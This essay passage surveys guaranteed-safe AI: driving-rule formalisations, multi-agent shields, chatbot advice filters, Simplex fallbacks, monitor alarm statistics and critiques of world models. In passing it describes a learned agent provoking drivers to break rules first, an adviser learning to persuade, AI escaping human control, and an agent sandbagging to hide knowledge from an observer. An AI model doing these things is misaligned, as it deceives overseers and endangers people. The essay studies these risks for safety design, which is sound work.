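Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define "cause" by turning common-sense rules of driving into mathematics. A driver must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way when others haven't given it, and must be careful where visibility is poor. Each rule specifies how a car must respond when a situation becomes dangerous, and a driver who doesn't respond that way is responsible for any crash that follows. They prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds as the rules require, there are no collisions.

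When another driver breaks the rules, the car must still avoid an accident if it can do so without causing a different one. It plans its escape assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. This duty is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that an escape exists or will work.

What counts as reasonable behaviour depends partly on custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. A list of reasonable behaviours that fits one city may therefore not suit another.

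A guarantee that an automated car will never be at fault also doesn't limit the number of accidents. In the recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues studied, half of the drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car left a gap of less than 7.6 metres. With the limits in the example above, even two cars driving at 5 m/s need 10.6 metres between them, so many of these cut-ins would probably require the automated car to brake. If the driver behind is following too closely, they may crash into it. People could then be hurt, perhaps more often than with a human driver, even though the automated car was not at fault. The car would meet its specification but could still exceed the cap on relative harm in Ammann's plan.

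This gap is more worrying when the agent learns. If it is rewarded for fast journeys and constrained only to avoid blame, it could learn manoeuvres that provoke other drivers into breaking the rules first.

I think the compromise is reasonable for roads, where traffic law already sets out who should do what, and courts and insurers deal with those who break it. No such rules cover most of what a general AI system might do, so its designers would have to invent rules for other people and then persuade them to comply.

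### Shields that rely on each other

When the other parties are machines, engineers can put a shield on each one to enforce the rules. Engineers can then design each shield on the assumption that the others enforce the rules too. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning and have long used it to verify large systems piece by piece.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) build shields for a line of cars, each of which must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. Without further assumptions, no shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a halt, and it could then no longer control its distance to the car in front. A shield does exist if each car may assume that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind ensures.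 The assumptions run in a fixed order from the back of the line to the front, so the guarantees aren't circular.

Splitting the problem up also makes shields much faster to compute. For three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres, one central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and Brorholt and colleagues could reuse it for every car in a line of ten. They saw no safety violations when they tested the trained policies.

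Some tasks need promises in both directions. Suppose two robots can each choose 0 or 1, and only both choosing 1 is unsafe. If neither knows what the other will do, both must always choose 0, even if the team would get more reward when one of them chooses 1. If robot 2 promises always to choose 0, robot 1 is free to choose 1. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for sets of such promises, which they call contracts. They avoid circular reasoning by checking all the promises in a contract together in a single safety game.

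In three of the six test environments, no set of separate shields could meet the chosen specification while allowing for anything the teammates might do. In one, a warehouse, a robot may be blocking another that is carrying a shelf. No action by the blocking robot is safe against everything the carrier might do, so its list of permitted actions can become empty, which is the freezing robot problem again. In another, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the third must always have a way back. The runner can never enter if the door-holders may leave at any time, but it can if they are guaranteed to stay until it reaches the goal.

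In the environments where ordinary separate shields exist, Adalat and colleagues found that agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and nearly as much as a shielded team under central control. To find a contract in the largest cases, they considered up to 12,001 candidates and could certify at most 390.

| Method | What it assumes about the others |
|---|---|
| Separate shields without promises | Nothing, so there may be no permitted action |
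| One central shield | They communicate constantly and obey the same shield |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Those earlier in a fixed order keep their promises |
| Adalat and colleagues | Everyone keeps the promises in a jointly checked contract |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Other drivers stay within reasonable limits |

Contracts also help with software updates. A promise that a shield enforces holds for any policy behind that shield, so a company can retrain its cars without affecting anyone else's certificate, as long as it doesn't change the shields. This is an advantage over certificates that expire with each new version. But competing companies must agree on a contract and prove to each other that their shields are in place, and such a contract can't bind pedestrians.

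### When the action is a piece of advice

Unlike a car, which affects the world by moving, a chatbot affects it mostly through what people do with its words. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the safety game to this case. The AI system picks a message, a virtual adversary picks the person's worst response, and a filter replaces any message after which the system could no longer avoid harm.

If the adversary may choose anything a person is physically able to do, the reader could swallow the whole bottle after reading "take two tablets", "take twenty tablets", or no answer at all. The worst case is equally bad for every message, so a filter based on this game can't distinguish good advice from bad. A robot in a corridor can stop as a safe fallback, but an adviser can't rely on staying silent in the same way.

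The list of responses must therefore depend on the message. *Human-AI Safety* calls the listed responses "allowable" and lets designers choose how broad the list is. They might exclude reckless behaviour, such as someone knowingly taking a harmful action. Under the theorem, if the filter starts from a state it correctly classifies as safe, and the person's responses are all allowable, the system will never reach a state that it classifies as a failure.

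Each exclusion is an empirical claim about people, such as "nobody who has read that a mushroom is deadly will eat it." Almost everyone behaves this way, but the proof holds only if every user does. If one reader in 100,000 ignores the warning, about 100 out of ten million will. The claim can also become less true over time, for example if people come to trust an adviser and stop checking what it tells them.

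Ordinary advice involves many such claims. In an example from *Human-AI Safety*, a user whose parents are out asks how to make popcorn, and the assistant suggests covering a bowl with a plate and microwaving it for four minutes. Depending on the bowl, this may be fine or start a fire. GPT-4 recognised several of the dangers when asked about the conversation afterwards. The proposal is to use such models to generate possible human responses in advance. This should catch many hazards, but even a varied sample will not include every possible response.

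The theorem also covers only failures that the system can recognise. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user. The paper predicts that systems with learned components will offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare disasters will remain possible. Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar difficulty in specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, since whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts about the world.

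An experiment by Pandya and colleagues shows how much depends on what is assumed about the person. Besides the guardrail that stepped in only when needed, they tested one that advised the simulated driver at every step. Like the first, it had information about the right way to steer.

| Adviser | Success with an ordinary simulated driver | Success with one who heeds only urgent advice |
|---|---|---|
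| Before safety training | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| After safety training | 84.9% | 53.3% |

Training the adviser raised its success rate by 2.5 and 10.4 percentage points, but changing the driver lowered it by more than 30 points. Both drivers were the same language model given different instructions, and real people differ from one another in many more ways.

The trained adviser also learned to write its suggestions to the second driver in capital letters and to stress the danger. This helped here because the danger was real. But a system that chooses messages for their effect on people is learning to persuade, and *Human-AI Safety* warns that others could use the same methods to manipulate users. It argues that a filter is harder to misuse this way if it treats all plausible responses alike instead of estimating which are likely. That is a good reason to keep the list of plausible responses broad,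 but fewer messages pass the filter as the list grows.

Worst-case assumptions about people work much better when the system controls something that the harm requires. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its designers can assume that every customer is malicious and still fill most orders, because they need to know what a sequence could do, not what the customer is likely to do. Designers could use the same reasoning to stop a chatbot from giving out instructions for a weapon that few people could build without them. It doesn't help with the tablets, because the user already has them.

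## Can monitoring and a safe fallback handle the errors that remain?

Ranges of probabilities, many theories and worst-case lists all leave some errors in the world model, such as a state that nobody thought of or a habit that drivers pick up next year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a second safeguard after deployment. A monitor compares events with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, a backup system takes over and brings the system to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The certificate can also have an expiry date, after which the system must pass verification again or stop.

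Monitoring and a safe fallback are appealing because they can keep a system safe even when its model is wrong. This works only if the monitor detects the error before the system does something irreversible, the system can still reach a safe state, and the fallback does not depend on the same wrong model.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The design comes from control engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets factories and defence systems install new software without shutting down. Many plants kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output, but identical copies share every design error. Voting also hinders upgrades,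 because a new version has no effect if it runs on a minority of the computers, and if it runs on a majority, its errors determine the output.

Simplex instead uses two different controllers, a complex one that performs better and a simple one that is easier to verify. Their outputs can differ as long as both keep the plant safe. Sha and colleagues compare the simple controller to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

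They divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states, where damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. The simple controller takes over before the margin runs out. The switch only has to check that the simple controller could still recover from the state the complex controller's command would lead to, not whether the command is a good one.

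A shield that replaces unsafe actions with braking works much like Auto GCAS, an example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Auto GCAS keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The complex controller in such a design can even be a human pilot.

In traditional Simplex, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single false alarm shuts out the main controller for good. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) retrain the neural controller after a hand-over and can then return control to it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check safety while the system runs, so engineers don't have to verify the fallback in advance. In one of their case studies, a system using neural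 networks provably kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Most of these designs switch to a backup when the system gets near the edge of its safe region, which helps only if engineers have put the edge in the right place. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that can also trigger the switch when uncertainty about the system's behaviour grows. Guaranteed-safe AI needs this kind of monitor. Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme proposes tracking the quantities that the safety proof relies on, to detect when the real environment departs from the model. In Ammann's 2026 plan, one certificate may cover the combined behaviour of the main controller, the monitor and the backup.

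### How many failures it takes to raise the alarm

In the merging example, the model predicts a collision risk of 0.001 per merge, but drivers have stopped yielding and the true risk is 0.01. The simplest monitor counts collisions and keeps a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is if the risk is 0.01 than if it is 0.001. Each collision multiplies the ratio by 10, and each safe merge multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 1,000. If the model is right, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm to one in 1,000.

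With a true risk of $q$ and a modelled risk of $p$, the logarithm of the ratio grows at each merge by an average of

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Here $D$ is 0.0141. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so the alarm takes about $6.91/0.0141$, or 490, merges, during which about five collisions happen. (The exact average is nearer 550 merges, because the last collision usually pushes the ratio well past 1,000.) Lowering the threshold to 20 cuts the delay to about 210 merges and two collisions, but the chance of a false alarm may then be as high as 5%.

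When the true risk and the modelled risk are both small, the number of disasters before the alarm depends almost entirely on the ratio between them. If disasters happen once in a million steps and the model predicts one in ten million, the alarm sounds after about five disasters, or roughly five million steps. If the true risk is twice the modelled one, it sounds after about 36. No threshold can make the alarm sound before the first disaster, because a record without disasters always fits the lower risk better. A monitor that counts disasters can therefore only limit how many follow the first.

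### Signs that come before harm

The alarm sounds much sooner if the merging car counts drivers who refuse to yield. Refusals have risen from 2% to 20% of merges, so $D$ is 0.298. The alarm then takes about 23 merges to sound, and the chance of a collision before that is a little under one in four.

Small changes take longer to detect but also do less harm. If refusals rise only from 2% to 3%, a monitor designed for that change needs about 3,100 merges to detect it. Meanwhile, the collision risk is 0.15% per merge, still below the shield's limit of 0.2%.

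The monitor must also detect changes that come late. Over 10,000 ordinary merges, the ratio for refusals falls so low that, if drivers then changed, it would need more than 5,000 further merges to recover. The standard solution is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The limit on false alarms then no longer covers the car's whole life. In the worst case, a monitor with a threshold of 1,000 may raise a false alarm about every 1,000 merges. That rate is tolerable if the main controller can regain control after each one.

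An early sign helps only with the kinds of trouble it precedes. If collisions increase because the car's brakes are worn, drivers will yield as often as ever and the refusal monitor won't raise an alarm. Engineers can add monitors for the brakes, tyres and cameras, but someone has to think of each one. Comparing every prediction with the next camera image, as Cao and Bansal do, catches more kinds of trouble but still misses anything that both the prediction and the image leave out.

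The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes how testing and verification can help design a monitor. Tests reveal failures to watch for and help set the alarm thresholds, while verification supplies the properties the monitor should check. This is sensible, but a hazard missing from both the tests and the proofs is likely to be missing from the monitor.

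### Certificates that expire

An expiry date limits how long an undetected error can cause damage. If the car makes 1,000 merges a week and drivers' behavior changes just after the engineers issue a certificate, about ten collisions would follow before a one-week certificate expires, compared with one or two for a one-day certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a short horizon makes verification easier.

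These figures assume that the next verification detects the change. If engineers rerun the same verifier on the same model, the car will pass every time, so renewal has to depend on new evidence. A short period doesn't supply much. A day's 143 merges are enough to show that the refusal rate is nowhere near 20%, but showing that the collision risk is still below 0.1% would take about 3,000 merges without a collision, or three weeks of driving. A daily certificate therefore also has to rely on early signs, and it will miss any change that those signs don't reveal.

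With an expiring certificate, the car stops by default and needs a positive result to continue. This is an advantage over a monitor alone, which may break down without raising an alarm, leaving the car to drive on.

The car must also be able to stop when the certificate expires, which is hard to do safely in the fast lane of a motorway, so the certificate has to cover the stopping manoeuvre too. If the next check fails or comes too late, the car makes the stop that the verifier has already certified.

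### Proving safety for a whole family of models

A monitor can also make a shield less restrictive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a family of models that differ in some unknown quantity, such as the slope of a railway track. Before deployment, engineers do the difficult work of proving that the shield is safe for every model in the family. As the system runs, its measurements rule out some of the models, and the shield permits more actions when the worst remaining case improves. These updates only require the system to change a few numbers and evaluate a formula.

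One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. A train at speed $v$ whose brakes slow it at a rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. Suppose the train is moving at 20 m/s, its brakes slow it at 1 m/s² on level track, and a constant slope reduces this by at most 0.5 m/s². Without measurements of the slope, the shield must assume the steepest one and start braking 400 metres before the point, although 200 metres would be enough on level track.

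The train's sensors measure the effect of the slope with a random error that has a standard deviation of, say, 0.1 m/s². To limit the probability that the bound on the slope is wrong to $10^{-8}$, the shield needs a margin of 0.56 m/s² on a single reading, which is worse than assuming the steepest slope. Averaging 25 readings cuts the margin to 0.11 m/s². If the average reading is zero, the shield can assume braking at 0.89 m/s², and the distance falls to 225 metres.

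On a real line the slope changes, so old readings become less useful as the train moves. The system must choose between a few fresh readings and many older ones, and decide how to divide its safety budget, the total probability that any of its bounds is wrong. Feng and colleagues let a learned policy make these choices, but it must choose readings without seeing their values, and it can't reuse a reading at a later step. Otherwise it could keep picking readings that happened to make the track look flat, just as a planner picks plans that its model wrongly rates as safe.

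Their unusually strong main theorem guarantees that if the environment fits the family and the budget is $\varepsilon$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, however long it lasts. The crossing robot with a lifetime budget had to stop crossing once it had used up the budget. Here the system uses its budget on learning rather than on risky actions, so when the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but the train keeps running. The train can keep running because braking works in every model of the family.

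Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of the trains, a robot with a lamp that had to find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft that had to avoid another plane. The fixed shield in the table uses the same proofs but never narrows the family.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
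| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisier sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot at the river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Agents with either shield never crashed during or after training. Unshielded agents still crashed occasionally after training in all but one task, with an average of 25 crashes in the aircraft task. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that agents lost with the fixed shield. At the river, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to walk to the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the water until it found the bridge, while the fixed shield kept it from crossing at all.

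The aircraft task also suggests a way to deal with other people. The shield treats the other plane as an adversary until the agent has evidence that it follows the collision-avoidance rules. Once the evidence is good enough, the agent can make a gentler manoeuvre, which is less wasteful than assuming the worst about everybody. But the other plane's type is fixed for the whole encounter, so the family of models doesn't include a pilot who follows the rules at first and then stops.

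All the guarantees depend on the environment fitting the family of models. Feng and colleagues built their simulations to fit, so the tests don't check this assumption. Experts also have to write each family by hand. The proofs are manageable for systems this small. Of the 32 statements, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Writing a family of models for a city, or for the users of a chatbot, and completing the proofs would be much harder.

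Narrowing the family also doesn't test whether the family is right. The shield adopts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one. If the track is steeper than any model in the family allows, the readings will show it, but the shield will keep using the old limit. Catching this error would require a separate monitor that raises an alarm when such readings occur.

### When the fallback shares the model's mistake

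In the system of Feng and colleagues, the monitor and the fallback both come from the same model of the train. Suppose wet leaves on the rails reduce the braking to 0.7 m/s². A shield built for braking of 0.89 m/s² lets the train run at full speed until it is 225 metres from the limit, but the train needs 286 metres to stop. It passes the limit at about 33 km/h with its brakes fully on. A sensor that measures only the slope gives no warning, because the weaker braking doesn't show until the train brakes.

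If the main controller and the fallback each fail once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If wet leaves make both fail once in 10,000 times, the joint rate is at least a hundred times higher, however good the two controllers are otherwise. Nuclear engineers have long worried about such shared failures. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants points to software faults shared by identical copies as the main cause of joint failures. The paper describes using different designs as the established defence.

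Different designs are not enough if they rely on the same false assumption about the world. For a software agent, that assumption can be very basic. In tests that the AI company Anthropic described in September 2026, the false assumption was that the surroundings were simulated.

A fallback can avoid sharing many of the main controller's mistakes by assuming less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup of a self-driving car a smaller core specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The merging car's main controller needs an accurate estimate of how often drivers yield, but to drop back into its own lane and slow down, the car mostly needs working brakes and some space. Its forecasts of human behaviour can be badly wrong without affecting the fallback much, which is a strength of the approach because people are the hardest part of the world to model. This independence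 is much harder to achieve with a learned backup policy, which may have picked up its errors from the same world model as the agent.

Even a simple fallback affects people, though. Drivers in the example stopped yielding because the car always gave way, and a more sensitive monitor would make it give way more often. People could also set off the alarm on purpose to delay the car.

### Acts that nobody can take back

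Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe the state of the plant and control it. A car comes close to meeting this assumption. Its sensors measure its speed and position, and it can usually stop within seconds. Once it has stopped in a safe place, people can take as long as they like to find out what went wrong.

If an AI agent that handles a company's e-mail sends a customer's medical records to the wrong person, no fallback can undo the disclosure. If the agent publishes a program with a security hole, thousands of strangers may have copies within an hour. A monitor can keep the agent from repeating these mistakes, but it can't reverse the harm already done. Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave doctors unable to use either system.

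Designers can make some of these acts reversible by having the agent work on a copy of the records, or by holding each message for an hour before it goes out. The delay helps only if the mistake can be detected within that hour. A second program might detect that the address doesn't match the patient, for example. But if the only sign of a mistake is the recipient's reaction, the delay doesn't help, because the recipient can't react until the message is sent.

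A staged release can reveal common faults, but it can miss rare or delayed ones. Suppose the agent's program first goes to 100 computers and then to a million. If a fault destroys the data on one computer in 50, the trial has an 87% chance of revealing it, and about two computers will lose their data. If the fault strikes one computer in 10,000, the trial has only a 1% chance of revealing it, and the full release would then destroy the data on about 100 computers. If the fault does nothing until a certain date next year, the trial will find nothing, and every computer will fail on the same day. For an act like this, the verifier has to be right before the release, because the monitor would detect the fault only once the disaster had begun.

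## How do defenders answer the charge that no world model is accurate enough?

A verifier can catch a hidden fault before a release only if its world model is accurate enough. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI say that, for most of the dangers people worry about, nobody will have such a model in time. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library.

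### What the critics say

Dickson starts with a success, the software on the Perseverance rover. Before the rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that this software was free of certain kinds of bugs. But they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have ended the mission.

Extending the proof to the landing would have required exact rules for the atmosphere, the parachute and the ground. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete rule sets that a theorem prover can use, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. In Dickson's main example, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about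 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety methods, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed-safe AI shifts the problem without solving it. Instead of arguing directly that their AI system is safe, developers have to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

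Critics note that large neural networks have far too many parameters for existing verification tools, so nobody can prove much about their weights. Ammann largely accepts this but replies that the proposals don't need such proofs, because they concern what a system's outputs do in the world model. A shield likewise works without any knowledge of how the agent works inside.

### Is it enough to state the assumptions?

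Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the charge applies to every way of making AI safe, because every method depends on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure that it does by other means either.

Writing assumptions down does help. Someone who reads "98% of drivers yield" is more likely to ask what happens once drivers get used to the car than someone who reads a report of 10,000 safe merges. Explicit assumptions also let people work out how much to trust a guarantee. Suppose a certificate puts the risk at one in a million, provided that 20 independent assumptions hold, and experts are 99% certain of each. The chance that all of them hold is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, and in the other 18% of cases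 the guarantee doesn't apply. To get the chance of a false assumption down to one in a million, the experts would have to be 99.999995% certain of each.

But people can state only the assumptions they have noticed. Engineers who forget about fog don't write "fog makes no difference" in their model.

Some methods also need weaker assumptions than others. If a car completes 3,000 merges without a collision, engineers can be 95% confident that the collision rate was below 0.1%, whatever causes collisions. To apply this figure to future merges, they must assume that conditions stay the same. A proof from a model fitted to the same merges needs that assumption and a correct list of states. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that road tests take impractically long to establish very small risks. Ammann claims only that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't clearly need more assumptions, or more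 contentious ones, than other approaches.

Using a world model shifts the problem from checking the AI system to checking the model, which is worthwhile only if the model is easier to check. A power company, for example, could audit one model of its grid and use it to check every new version of its control software. Threat modelling also relies on a world model, because a list of what could go wrong is an informal one. An informal model may be enough for a short argument, but a formal one is useful when so many parts interact that people lose track.

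### Can a model be accurate without being exact?

Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a guarantee needs an accurate model but not an exact one. A model that puts a machine's temperature at exactly 43.7 degrees is almost certainly wrong, but one that only puts it below 50 degrees may well be right, and that may be enough to prove that the machine won't overheat. Like the abstractions behind the first shields, such a model may include behavior that can't happen, but it never leaves out behavior that can. Researchers call this a sound overapproximation. The model can also cover a range of starting conditions, so it doesn't need complete data about them.

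Ammann applies the same reasoning to Dickson's virus. Predicting how often a patient will cough would indeed take an impossible simulation. But to show that a virus can't infect people, researchers would "just" have to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model how they interact within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. Like other overapproximations, the check would be too strict, and would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also cover only human infection, so a virus that kills wheat would pass. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on this check is beyond current capabilities.

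As this reply says, a model doesn't have to be exact, but somebody still needs a good reason to believe a bound such as "below 50 degrees". The ranges must also stay narrow as the model runs. If the distance between two possible positions doubles every second, an uncertainty of one millimetre grows to about a metre after ten seconds and a kilometre after twenty. A sound model must then allow for nearly every outcome, so the verifier can approve almost nothing. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

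Ammann's examples of good approximations include a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players. Ammann notes that nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation. The robot can play without such a limit because a mistake only loses it a point, but a safety certificate requires one.

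Dickson also objects that advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate for systems where engineers can offer only estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice, since a proof can also establish that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. Ammann is right, and such a bound fits the definition of guaranteed-safe AI. But the proof shows only that the bound follows from the probabilities in the model. For physical systems, engineers usually estimate those probabilities from past records, and the proof doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

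### What if the laws of physics are already known?

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, rejects Dickson's claim that the rules are missing. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have models of fluids, structures and electronics, and some researchers have started to write such models in the languages of theorem provers. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise consider the best current theories completely accurate in certain domains. A specification could require the system to stay within those domains.

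But someone who knows the laws may still be unable to calculate what follows from them. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of just 300 particles with two states each can take $2^{300}$ numbers, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the immense amount of computing required and suggest building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

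A chain of layers like this counts as a proof only if each approximation has a proven limit on its error. But engineers measure many of the quantities they need, such as the friction of a tyre on a wet road, because deriving them from particle physics is hopeless. Measuring reintroduces sampling error, and tomorrow's road may differ from the one they measured.

Engineers also can't work out from physical laws, however detailed, what is in a system's surroundings, such as leaves on the rails or a hidden side street. They can use mechanics to calculate a train's stopping distance on leaf-covered rails only once somebody knows the leaves are there.

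Omohundro argues more convincingly that engineers can build machines that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every machine that could exist. Chip designers already follow rules, such as a minimum distance between wires, that keep the messier physics from changing what the chip computes. These rules make the chip behave simply enough for a simple model of it to be accurate. The argument works for things that people build and control, so it is a good answer for a data centre but a weak one for a street.

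### Does a dangerous AI system need a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans, which it could do only in a world predictable enough for planning. They infer that if AI systems can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

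*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this argument. It proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose the delivery robot must commit to one of two tasks with its first action. Both involve waiting at the kerb on 20 separate occasions when a car is coming. The robot succeeds at the first task if the road then clears at most $r$ times, and at the second if it clears more than $r$ times. If the road clears with probability 0.7 each time, a perfect agent chooses the second task when $r$ is below 14 and the first when $r$ is 14 or more. An observer who knows nothing about traffic can try each value of $r$, see where the choice changes, and estimate the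 probability as 14/20. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the observer recovers the whole MDP.

Two numbers determine how accurate the result is. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ says how far it falls short: its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth $n$, the error in the recovered probability $\hat P$ satisfies

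$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest error if the true probability is 0.7 | Largest error if it is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.069 | 0.0047 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.0068 | 0.00047 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.0014 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.00068 | 0.000047 |

An agent needs a more accurate model to pursue longer goals, even if it usually fails. But its model may be very inaccurate for rare events. In the first row, the possible error for an event with probability 0.001 is almost five times that probability, so the model could give the event a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues note that any agent with a limited horizon or some failures may not have to learn some unlikely transitions.

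They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, with an average error roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. So the result seems fairly robust, at least in small worlds.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. It also gives a sharper bound for agents that don't, using simpler choices, such as whether to aim for $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row. The original bound requires goals with 42 million sub-goals to guarantee that a perfect agent knows a probability of 0.7 to within 0.0001, while Cifuentes's bound requires about 500,000.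 Even with a model error of 0.0001 per step, the delivery robot's guarantee was almost gone after 15 minutes. So an agent could plan very well without the theorem implying that it has a model accurate enough to certify safety for long, although the agent may know more than the theorem implies.

Planning an attack and proving safety also require different knowledge, so the world may be predictable enough for an AI system to plan an attack but too unpredictable for a verifier to prove safety. The AI system needs only one plan whose steps it understands, and it can correct mistakes as it goes. Even a 50% chance of success can make it extremely dangerous. A verifier has to limit the total probability of everything that could go wrong, perhaps to one in a million.

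The theorem's assumptions also leave out some of the cases that matter most for safety:

- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that nobody can undo.
- The transition probabilities must stay fixed, which rules out drivers who learn that the car always backs down.
- The goals must concern the real state of the world. Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about its own observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A factory controller that wants a good reading on its pollution meter may have no idea what leaks out elsewhere.
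- The goals must be long. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

Agents can also do harm without a reliable plan. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records by mistake, we can't infer that anyone could have predicted the damage. The defence is therefore reasonable for scenarios in which a highly intelligent AI schemes to cause harm, but it barely applies to accidents.

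### Can people use the model inside an agent?

Richens and colleagues see their theorem as good news for safety. A common worry is that AI systems will learn to act in environments that people can't model. If every sufficiently capable agent contains an accurate model that improves as the agent becomes more capable, people could in principle extract it and use it to check the agent's plans. Richens and colleagues call for practical methods of doing this.

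Their own procedure wouldn't work for a street. The observer has to supply the list of states, and the agent's answers only fill in the probabilities. With a million states and two actions, there are two trillion possible transitions, and each needs its own series of questions.

The error bound also depends on the agent's failure rate, which engineers could estimate by letting the agent attempt the tasks. But an attempt at the task above involves watching the road 20 times, so they could count how often it clears instead. And the agent has to try its best, because it could hide its knowledge of some danger by deliberately choosing the worse task, and the observer would then infer the wrong probability.

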